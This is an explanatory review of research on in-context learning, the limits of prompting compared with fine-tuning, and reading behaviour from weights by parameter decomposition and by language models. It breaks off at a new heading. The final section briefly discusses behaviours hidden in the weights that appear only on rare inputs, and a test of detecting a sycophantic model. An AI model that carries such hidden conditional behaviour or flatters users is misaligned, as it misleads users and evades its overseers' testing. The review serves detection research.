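*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared correct and random labels on 26 datasets. It tested six models with up to 175 billion parameters, each used in two ways. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. So did replacing the labels with random English words, which lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels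 directly. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were possible.

The experiment cannot show that models do not learn from the pairing of texts and labels, though many readers concluded this. In a task with two classes, random labels are right about half the time, so on average they favour neither the usual labelling nor its reverse. Even a model that could learn the reverse would get no evidence for it. Labels that were always wrong lowered the classification score of one of the models, GPT-J, by nearly 10 points.

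Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning. In their definition, a model that only recognises the task gives the same prediction however the examples' texts $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ are paired:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

They measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract ones, on 16 datasets and three model families. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models with 350 million parameters, and it barely improved with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with the correct labels.

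A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn whether "0" means good or bad, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues concede that such learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the pattern in the examples to concepts from its training. Their results on a harder task also suggest this. When models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with abstract labels rose much less with model size, perhaps because the models were worse at making that judgement in the first place.

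Flipped labels are a stricter test because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. Even a Bayesian model with a strong prior for the usual labels would switch to the flipped ones after enough examples, as with the unusual task described earlier, so a model that never switches is not using the evidence.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models ignored flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. Large models also learned labels with no related meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", and the largest could use them to classify lists of numbers by a linear rule. This last result is better evidence of learning than the film reviews are, because lists of numbers have no familiar classes that the model could simply rename. Training models to follow instructions improved their ability to learn new labels,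 but it increased their reliance on the usual meanings more.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually followed flipped labels significantly less accurately than ordinary ones, even with as many examples as each model could take. Even a perfect score on flipped labels could be explained without the context teaching the model anything. Training text contains sarcasm, games of opposites and lists of wrong answers, so a model may already have a stored way of reversing an answer, which the examples merely select.

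All these models are several years old, but the results are still useful. They show what each kind of label can test, and the same explanations could apply if a newer model succeeded with flipped or abstract labels.

### Separate heads for recognition and learning

If recognition and learning are different processes, they may use different parts of the network. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this. The two abilities competed during pre-training, and the stronger the competition, the worse the models learned from context. Adaptively combining two small models gave better results than one model with more than twice as many parameters.

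Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible. Each possible label $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, and a head raises the label's score if its own output $a$ points along $u_y$. Let $Pa$ be the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. Then, with $y^*$ as the correct label and $y'$ as any other,

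$$\text{recognition} = |Pa|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{|Pa|}$$

If the labels "positive" and "negative" have vectors of length 1 at right angles, a head that adds 2 to both labels' scores has a recognition score of 2.8 and a learning score of 0. It makes the model more likely to answer with one of the labels but does not help it choose between them. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's score and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's scores 1.4 on both measures.

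In models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the heads with the highest recognition scores were mostly different from those with the highest learning scores, and removing each group affected different parts of performance. Induction heads were much closer to the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning.

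This fits poorly with the idea that models learn new mappings from examples through induction heads, but it makes sense given how these heads work. After "Sentiment:", an induction head attends to whatever followed "Sentiment:" earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contains both kinds of review, the head attends to both "positive" and "negative".

The name "learning head" overstates what the score shows, though. The score is high for any head that favours the correct label, whether the head used the examples or an association already in the weights. With ordinary labels, "positive" for a good review could come from either. The second-layer heads that Singh and colleagues studied served both strategies in turn, which is another reason to doubt that a head's role shows where its information came from.

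### Learning a map from a list of words

A better test would give the model something that cannot be a stored mapping under a new name. Park and colleagues devised one in 2025, and Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated and extended it. They place common, unrelated words at random on a grid such as this one:

| city | ink | toy |
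|---|---|---|
| **air** | **baby** | **zoo** |
| **wing** | **cat** | **jam** |

The model receives only a long random walk across the grid, from each word to one of its neighbours, for instance "toy ink city air". In its training text, "ink" was unrelated to "city" or "baby". As the walk goes on, the model's vectors for neighbouring words move closer together, and distances between vectors come to match distances on the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, for grids of up to 25 words and for words arranged in a line.

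The context must supply about 81 bits to specify the arrangement of 25 words, compared with one bit for abstract labels in a two-class task. The new structure in the activations must therefore come from the prompt, but this does not establish whether the model can use it.

Lepori and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, the models had to name a possible next word, which they did reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. When the same walk was in the user's message and the reply began with a few other tokens, they did much worse, although their vectors reflected the grid equally well. A longer walk did not solve the problem.

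The other experiment put a simple puzzle after the walk. Given the examples "ink → cat" and "toy → jam", a model should infer the rule, which is to go two steps down, and answer "wing" for "city". The open models scored about 40% at best on a 4-by-4 grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the puzzle examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", because the model has them but does not use them.

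They also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. These models had some success when the words were in a line but failed almost completely on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. They could often identify a walk as coming from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, and a hint about its shape improved their answers. All four models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

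The open models' results may have a simple explanation. If attention heads mix each word's vector with those of the words just before it, words that often occur together will end up with similar vectors. The vectors would then form a grid even if no part of the network used them as a grid, and an induction head could continue the walk by copying an earlier neighbour. Neither process is enough to solve the puzzle, which requires a step that never occurred in the walk. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it shows why new structure in the activations is weaker evidence of learning than a correct answer to a new question.

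### What would settle the question

An experimenter can test whether context teaches a model something new, without searching the training text, by inventing the task at random. There are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ ways to arrange 25 given words on a grid, even if rotated and mirrored grids count as the same, and no model has enough weights to store them all. If a model correctly answers questions that depend on the whole arrangement, but does no better than chance without the walk, the context must have supplied the arrangement.

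By this standard, the claim that context only selects among stored mappings is false. Small networks that predict new Markov chains are counterexamples, and so is a language model that repeats a random string. The film-review experiments provide little evidence either way, because they require so little information from the context.

All of these results are consistent with a weaker claim, that context can supply new content but only for procedures that training has already stored. The new chains of Gibson and colleagues still had ten symbols, and each symbol depended only on the one before it. If they had given their network a source in which each symbol depended on the previous two, it would presumably have kept counting pairs, however long the sequence. A language model is less limited, since a prompt can describe an unfamiliar procedure and the model can carry it out in small steps it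 has already learned, much as a cook follows a recipe for a new dish. Whether such a combination of familiar steps counts as a new procedure is partly a matter of definition.

To test the weaker claim directly, researchers would have to control the training data of a capable language model. They could train two models on the same text, but remove all examples of one family of tasks, such as ciphers of every kind, from one model's training. They would then give both models the same prompts about newly invented ciphers. If the model trained without ciphers never did as well as the other, even with very long prompts and written instructions, this would mean that only training can provide the procedures and that context supplies the content they work on. If it did as well after seeing more examples, the number of extra examples would measure how much the context had taught it. Deciding what to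 remove would be hard, because spelling games, codes in computer programs and foreign alphabets all give some practice in replacing one symbol with another.

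## What prompts cannot bring out of fixed weights

If a prompt can only use what training has put into a model, further training should be able to produce some behaviours that no prompt can. This is hard to show for a given model because it requires ruling out every possible prompt. Genewein and colleagues found a case simple enough to settle with a short calculation.

### One coin or two

They trained small networks on tosses of the coins described earlier, which come in every bias. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of such a coin, the best estimate of the probability of another head is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A prompt for such a network is a made-up series of tosses placed before the real ones.

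Suppose someone wants the network to expect heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 200 heads and 800 tails works, because it gives a prediction of 201/1002, or about 0.2006, and a few more tosses hardly change it. A prompt of three tails gives exactly 1/5, but the next toss moves the prediction to 1/3 if it is heads or 1/6 if it is tails.

Now suppose the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The table compares the ideal predictions for this task with those of a perfectly trained network.

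| Real tosses so far | Ideal for the two coins | Network, no prompt | Network, prompted with 3 heads and 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 80 heads, 20 tails | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The balanced prompt makes the predictions worse, because for this network it is evidence of a fair coin. A prompt with mostly heads would improve the predictions for one coin and worsen them for the other.

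No other series of tosses works either. After the prompt, the posterior probability of a bias $r$ is proportional to $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$, which has a single peak at $k/n$, but the task requires two peaks. The variance also shows this. Biases of 0.2 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.09, but the variance of the posterior is at most $1/(4(n+3))$. This bound is 0.083 with no prompt and shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

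Genewein and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer and a recurrent network. They tried every hard prompt of six tosses and trained soft prompts of six vectors. For the coin with a bias of 0.2, the soft prompts made both networks' predictions optimal, but no hard prompt of six tosses did. The soft prompts were tuned on sequences of 50 tosses but worked nearly as well up to 200. For the two-coin task, soft prompts helped, but neither network reached the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Fine-tuning all the weights did reach it, as did LoRA in the transformer. LoRA needs less compute and adds a small trained update to some of the weight matrices.

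The calculation does not cover soft prompts, whose vectors do not correspond to any series of tosses and can put the network into states that no real series would produce. Soft prompts failed on the two-coin task in experiments, but a better search might find one that succeeds.

The limit also depends on the training data. A network trained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 would still treat both biases as possible after a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails. Genewein and colleagues also describe an ideal predictor that treats the prompt as a program specifying which mixture to expect, so a prompt can produce any mixture. They consider this construction artificial, but a language model is closer to it than a coin network is. Someone can tell a language model that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, while a coin network has only two tokens and no sequence of them can express this.

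### Soft prompts and random weights

Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for untrained networks. With a tuned prompt of six vectors, a transformer with random weights came close to optimal predictions for coins of every bias and for the two-coin task, but its predictions deteriorated quickly after the 50 tosses used for tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained recurrent network.

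Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that, for almost every one-layer attention network with random weights and any reasonably smooth function, there is a soft prompt that makes the network approximate the function. Training had stored nothing in these networks, so a soft prompt that produces a behaviour is not by itself evidence that training stored that behaviour.

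Their proof constructs the prompt from $n$ sample inputs $x_i$ and the function's values $y_i$ at those inputs. For each sample, they solve a small set of linear equations to find a prompt vector with two properties. The network's attention to it must depend on how close the query $x$ is to $x_i$, and the value it passes on must be $y_i$. Apart from a small error, the output is then

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-|x - x_i|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-|x - x_i|^2/2h^2}}$$

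which is an average of the stored values that gives more weight to samples near the query. The constant $h$ determines how near they have to be. Random matrices are good enough because the equations almost always have a solution if the network's vectors are slightly longer than its inputs.

In this construction, the prompt is a table of the function, and the random network only looks up values in it. The table can get very long. For a fairly smooth function of one variable, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many prompt vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a function of ten variables, halving the error takes 64 times as many.

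Language tasks seem to depend much more on what the weights hold. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tuned prefixes for a GPT-2 with random weights, and the results were barely better than always naming the most common class. Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy this way shows how much of a soft prompt's success depends on training.

### What a prefix does to attention

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors before the text at every layer instead of only at the input. Every hard or soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt placed before the text cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

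Suppose an attention head divides its attention among three words in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix vector attracts half of the attention, the words get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first still gets twice as much as the second. In general, if a prefix vector $s$ takes a share $\lambda$, the head's output changes from $t$ to

$$t' = (1-\lambda)\,t + \lambda\, W_O W_V s$$

The prefix weakens the original output and pushes it in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the text. Fine-tuning can change $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and therefore which words the head attends to.

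To see whether this matters, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits and then tuned prefixes for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Task for the prefix | What the network had learned | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort descending | Sort ascending | 0% |
| Any one of four tasks | All four: sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | 90% to 98% |
| Sort ascending, then add 1 | The same four | 93% |
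| Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | The same four | 1% |

In the first case, the network's only head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it start with the largest. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 85%. A small weight update was also enough for the counting task. In a four-layer network, LoRA reached 92% with as many trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix, while the prefix scored 0%.

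The proof applies to one layer at a time. A prefix shifts the first layer's output, which changes the vectors that the second layer compares, so it can change the second layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect is more restricted than the effect of changing the weights, but they leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

In their next paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that tuning a prefix for a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. This is consistent with the earlier paper because the result requires suitable weights and does not apply to whatever weights training happens to produce. Suitable weights make it unnecessary to change how the head attends to the text.

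Other universality proofs also rely on specially designed transformers, some of them impractical. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that one design would need a prompt of size $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short pairs of inputs and outputs.

Soft prompts often work well on large models. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) reports that soft prompts for a T5 model with 11 billion parameters came within a couple of percentage points of full fine-tuning on most of the SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks. This result fits the experiments with digits, because the model had probably already learned most of the skills it needed.

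### How much fits into a prompt

The number of possible hard prompts also limits what they can bring out. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but a one-token prompt can select at most 10 of them. Making every assignment selectable requires a prompt of at least ten tokens, one for each question's answer.

A single soft vector could in principle select any of the $10^{10}$ outputs, and Petrov and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer in which it does. In LLaMA-7B, they found that prompting with each of the model's 32,000 tokens alone gave 24,426 different completions, while an incomplete search over single soft vectors gave 46,812.

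Meyer and colleagues proved that this advantage has a limit in every transformer. Similar prompts produce similar outputs, so only a finite number of soft prompts have noticeably different effects. Let $L$ bound how much the network can amplify a small change in its input, $r$ be the greatest length of its vectors, and $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error. For answers that are one vector long, a prompt of $m$ vectors can reliably make the model memorise at most about

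$$m\,\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}$$

arbitrary answers. If $r/\varepsilon$ is 30 and $L$ is 1,000, this is about five answers per prompt vector. Raising $L$ to a million increases it only to eight. Beyond the limit, the share of possible answer lists that some prompt could produce falls exponentially.

A second theorem by Meyer and colleagues caps the number of memorised answers, however long the prompt is. The cap in their proof grows exponentially with the width of the network, roughly as $(2Lr)^d$ for vectors of $d$ numbers. With a width of 768 and $2Lr = 10$, it would be around $10^{768}$ answers. That is far too many to explain problems in ordinary use, although they present the theorem as a formal explanation of why models do worse with long contexts. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), longer prefixes stopped helping at about 200 vectors for summarising text and 10 for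 describing tables, so something else must limit prefixes much sooner.

Both theorems are about arbitrary answers, such as a list of random telephone numbers. By contrast, a prompt that asks a model to double numbers doesn't have to contain any of the answers.

### Finding a hard prompt

Even if a suitable prompt exists, it may be very hard to find. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem of deciding whether a transformer has a hard prompt that produces the desired answers to given queries, within limits on the loss and the prompt's length. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for a single query. Anyone can check a proposed prompt by running the model, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns each logic puzzle into a transformer that has a working prompt only if the puzzle has a solution.

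This result concerns the worst case, and most real searches may be easier. Still, failing to find a prompt for some behaviour is weak evidence that none exists.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of queries, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. Long, arbitrary answers require long prompts, and a long prompt draws attention away from the query. If a head scored all tokens equally, a ten-token query would get half of the attention after a ten-token prompt, but only 0.01% after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. In any transformer, a long enough prompt therefore leaves the query so little influence that, if the prompt produces a certain answer to one query, it produces that answer almost as reliably for any other query with the same length and last token.

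"Long enough" may be longer than any prompt in use, because attention heads do not score all tokens equally. Under softmax, a token that scores 20 points higher than every other token still gets 99.8% of the attention in a context of a million tokens. Reducing its share to half would take about half a billion tokens.

Another of their theorems shows that a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the model's average loss per token over the whole answer. Short prompts can still be very effective. The instruction "Answer in French" makes the first word of a French essay much more probable, but after a few sentences the essay itself shows that the text is in French, and the instruction adds little. The average loss over a long essay therefore barely changes, even though the model would probably have started in English without the instruction.

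### Prompts as programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which seems to conflict with all these limits. The order of the claims in their theorem matters:

$$\exists\ \text{transformer}\quad \forall\ \text{computable functions}\quad \exists\ \text{prompt}\quad \forall\ \text{inputs}: \text{ the output is correct}$$

There is one transformer for all functions, and Qiu and colleagues designed it for the purpose. Its weights carry out instructions in a very simple programming language, and each prompt is a program in that language. For example, this program, slightly simplified, changes a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1:

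0. If the cell contains 1, go to line 3.
1. Write 1.
2. If the cell contains 1, go to line 4.
3. Write 0.
4. Stop.

With instructions of this kind, and others for moving along two tapes of cells, a program can compute anything that a computer can.

The theorem cannot be extended to every transformer, because a network that always outputs zeros will do so whatever the prompt. The coin network and the network that sorts digits are different transformers from the one in the proof. We can therefore infer very little from Turing-completeness about what a prompt can get out of a given trained model.

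Yu and colleagues, however, also rule out specially designed transformers, so the order of the claims does not resolve their conflict with Qiu and colleagues. They attribute the conflict to differing assumptions. Qiu and colleagues replace softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the best-matching tokens, so a long prompt cannot overwhelm the query. They also assume exact arithmetic, put no limit on the prompt's length, and let the transformer write out its working before the answer. Yu and colleagues use softmax, limit the prompt's length and require the answer straight away. Their use of softmax is more realistic, but so is Qiu and colleagues' decision to allow written working, which reasoning models produce.

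The proof depends on the model writing out intermediate steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Hahn that transformers that answer immediately cannot always determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The task is easy if the model can write intermediate tokens. For the string 1011, it can write 1, 1, 0, 1, where each digit shows whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each step needs only the previous result and one new bit. The transformer in Qiu and colleagues' proof similarly records every step of the program as tokens and reads them back later. A computation that takes a Turing machine $t$ steps needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ tokens.

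Intermediate tokens also weaken the limit on prefixes. A prefix cannot change how a head divides its attention over a given text, but the model's own output adds to that text. A model that can sort in ascending order and reverse a list could sort in descending order by writing the ascending list first and then reversing it. The small network in the sorting experiment could not do this, because it had never learned to reverse a list.

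### Testing a large model

Large language models can carry out many procedures described in a prompt, so in this respect they are more like the transformer of Qiu and colleagues than like the coin network. Nobody has proved that any of them can be prompted into every behaviour that fine-tuning could give it, but the limits that hold for every transformer are too loose to rule this out for ordinary tasks.

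An experiment could test whether prompting can match fine-tuning on a newly invented task. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of a large model with a small LoRA update until it solved new cases of the task. They would then try to get the same performance from the original model with written instructions, worked examples and soft prompts, and let it reason at length before answering. The soft prompts should have as many trainable numbers as the update. All the tests would have to use new cases, because a prompt tuned on a few examples might contain their answers. Yu and colleagues prove that success on the tuning examples guarantees success on other cases only if the number of examples grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

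If the fine-tuned copy succeeded and every prompt they tried failed, the researchers might still have missed a prompt that works. They could estimate how likely that is by training other copies to do similar tasks only after a secret prompt, then running the same search on them without using that prompt. If the search nearly always found a prompt that worked, its failure on the new task would be good evidence that no prompt could replace fine-tuning. If it usually failed, its failure on the new task would mainly show that the search was weak.

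## Can conditional behaviour be read from the weights alone?

Reading a behaviour from a model's weights has to mean finding out which contexts produce it without running the model on each one, because working out the response to a given prompt with pencil and paper is only a slow way of running the model. Trying every context is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens. Training can also leave behaviours that appear only on rare inputs, so ordinary testing misses them.

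Elhage and colleagues read some behaviour from the weight matrices of very small models without MLPs. Attempts to do the same with larger models began with single facts.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a method called causal tracing to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which a model completes with "Paris". They first ran the model normally and saved its activations. Then they added random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer favoured "Paris". Finally, they kept the noise but restored the saved activations at one position and layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" came back. Restoring the outputs of the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had an especially large effect, and they concluded that these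 MLPs store facts about the subject.

They then changed facts by editing one MLP matrix $W$. Let $k$ be the vector that $W$ receives for "Eiffel Tower", and $v$ the output that would make the model say "Rome". The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. This is a rank-one change like the patches of Dherin and colleagues, except that $C$ protects other inputs. Suppose $k$ is $(1, 0)$ and most other text produces $(1, 1)$. Without $C$, the edit would shift the output for $(1, 1)$ as much as for $k$. With $C$, the row that multiplies the input becomes nearly $(1, -1)$, which gives 1 for $k$ and 0 for $(1, 1)$.

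Causal tracing is meant to find where a model stores a fact, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers it identifies. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they report that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. This is possible because an edit can change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome" by adding enough "Rome" somewhere along the way to outweigh "Paris", without removing "Paris" from wherever the model stores it.

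Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, located two facts much earlier in the network. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". In the first layer's MLP, they found two rank-one pieces of the weights that mattered only for Bryant and one that mattered only for Woods. Suppressing a piece made the correct sport much less probable for that athlete and had little effect on the prediction for the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so they had suppressed the link from Woods to golf but not the link from golf to Woods.

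They suggest they may have found where the network stores the facts. But the first layer might only recognise the name, and a later layer might supply the sport. Suppressing the recognition would then have the same effect on these prompts. Asking the edited model where Bryant was born would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that no longer recognised the name should fail at that too.

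### Splitting the weights into components

Christensen and Smith found these pieces by parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts and asks which of them each input needs. It starts by writing every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Component $c$ reads the input along the direction $v_c$ and writes its result along $u_c$. There may be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The components must add up to the original weights, so the decomposition can't replace the network with a simpler one that behaves similarly.

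Next, a small auxiliary network learns to estimate how much each component matters on the current input. Its estimate $g_c(x)$ lies between 0 (the input $x$ does not need the component) and 1 (it needs all of it). To test the estimates, the method rebuilds the matrix with some components weakened or removed:

$$W'(x) = \sum_c \alpha_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c(x) \le \alpha_c \le 1$$

A component can take any strength from zero to full if $g_c(x) = 0$, but must stay as it is if $g_c(x) = 1$. Training adjusts the components and the estimates together. It penalises any change in the model's output and large values of $g_c(x)$, the latter so that as few components as possible count as necessary.

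This is the most precise version so far of the idea that patterns in the weights lie idle until a context activates them. A component is idle on an input if removing it makes no difference, and the method can measure how often components are idle.

Christensen and Smith first tried the decomposition on a two-layer transformer that had learned to copy the token after an earlier marker. It recovered the two steps of an induction head. The matrices that determine where to attend needed one component each, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed eleven, of which about five were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the head has to pass on which of 128 tokens it attended to, and a single direction can't carry that much information. The decomposition therefore separated the components used to find a token from the larger set that carries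 its identity.

### Removing the worst possible combination

The output must survive *any* combination of removals because the effects of components can cancel out. Suppose one component adds 3 to an activation and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the supposedly idle components at once would wrongly count these two as idle. Removing either one alone would shift the activation by 3.

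Earlier versions of the method tried random combinations, which rarely include the most damaging ones. If 50 components each add 1 and another 50 each subtract 1, tossing a coin to decide whether to remove each component typically shifts the total by about 5, while removing only the 50 that add 1 shifts it by 50.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the combination that most damages the output, and train the decomposition to withstand it. They applied this to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Any one input needed only a small fraction of the components. For a given number of active components, the decomposition reproduced the model's output better than transcoders, which approximate layers with simpler functions, and its components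 were about as easy to interpret as theirs.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her", and how it closes brackets. In attention layers, components usually spanned several heads. One component of the query weights responds to some forms of verbs such as "to be", and together with a component of the key weights, it detects phrases such as "it is". They also changed by hand part of how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected. This is good evidence that they understood that part, although they call the edit a proof of concept.

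The method assumes that a network has separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that someone could doubt whether "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their model is also very small, and even after each component is described, explaining how thousands of them interact would take much more work.

### Why the weights do not determine the components

Both the estimates $g_c(x)$ and the components themselves come from running the model on text. This isn't just a convenience, because a matrix can usually be split in many ways, and nothing in the matrix favours one of them. Take the 2-by-2 identity matrix:

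$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are always multiples of $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, the first split is better, because each input needs only one component. If they are always multiples of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, the second is better for the same reason. The weights are identical in both cases, so we need to know the inputs to tell which split is better.

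Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, base their method on this. They learn the features in a model's activations and the components of its weights together, and each component is switched on by one feature. They check the result at the output of the matrix being studied instead of the network's final output, which makes the method practical for larger models. The largest model they used was Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, though in the main comparison they decomposed only one matrix in each model.

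To test whether components had a recognisable meaning, they showed a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model chose correctly 62% of the time for the new method's components on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. On GPT-2 small, the new method also recovered known steps in how the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to".

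In the Qwen matrix, an average of 32 of the 36,864 components were active at each token, but Cao and colleagues chose 32 in advance, so it doesn't show how many the model needs. They also left out the test of removing components in arbitrary combinations, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret at this scale, but there is less assurance that those counted as inactive really are inactive. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction can change its meaning during a conversation. If so, a component tied to that direction may need a different description in each context.

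Parameter decomposition relies on data, which seriously limits what it can reveal about the weights alone. If the text used to train the decomposition never brings out some behaviour, nothing in that training favours separating the weights behind it from the rest. Those weights would presumably end up mixed into other components or in the remainder that the decomposition leaves unexplained. The method can therefore show how a model produces behaviour that someone has already seen, but it is much less clear that it can reveal new behaviour.

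### A language model as the reader

Weight-space programming allows a stricter test because the reader can be given only the weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what each network did. Astra identified Breakout with 99% confidence from the 17,253 weights of a network that played it.

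*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, using mostly new networks, more attempts, and grading rules written in advance. In the last three tasks below, the readers could write programs to analyse the weights but could not run the networks.

| What the reader had to find | GPT-6 Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Kundu) |
|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
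| The shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| The language of a model's training text | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| The attention head that copies earlier text | All 3 models | 15 of 15 attempts |
| Which of two models is sycophantic | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

The two readers examined different networks, so comparing the columns doesn't show which reader is better. The most notable difference in Kundu's results is between the third and fourth rows, which concern the same language models. Claude found the copying head every time, but it always said that the training text was English, which was right only for the English model.

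Kundu had removed the vectors that link characters to the rest of the network, so nothing showed directly which character was which. A copying head is a stored procedure that works for any characters, and multiplying weight matrices is enough to reveal it. What a model has learned about English or Python consists largely of associations between particular characters, which are much harder to recognise when the characters are unlabelled. They can still be recognised, since Astra got all six right. Claude estimated that the Python model used between 75 and 100 different characters, which suits computer code, but then explained this clue away.

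Prior knowledge also helped with the games. Kundu's networks received the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, and Claude could see which bytes had large weights. For Pong and Breakout, it recalled from published lists what those bytes stood for. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no matching list, and it was wrong in all five attempts. The inputs to Takehi and colleagues' networks formed a grid, and the prompt labelled them as "agent", "obstacles" and so on. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of code turn the first layer into a picture that a person could use to recognise most of the games.

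### Telling two models apart

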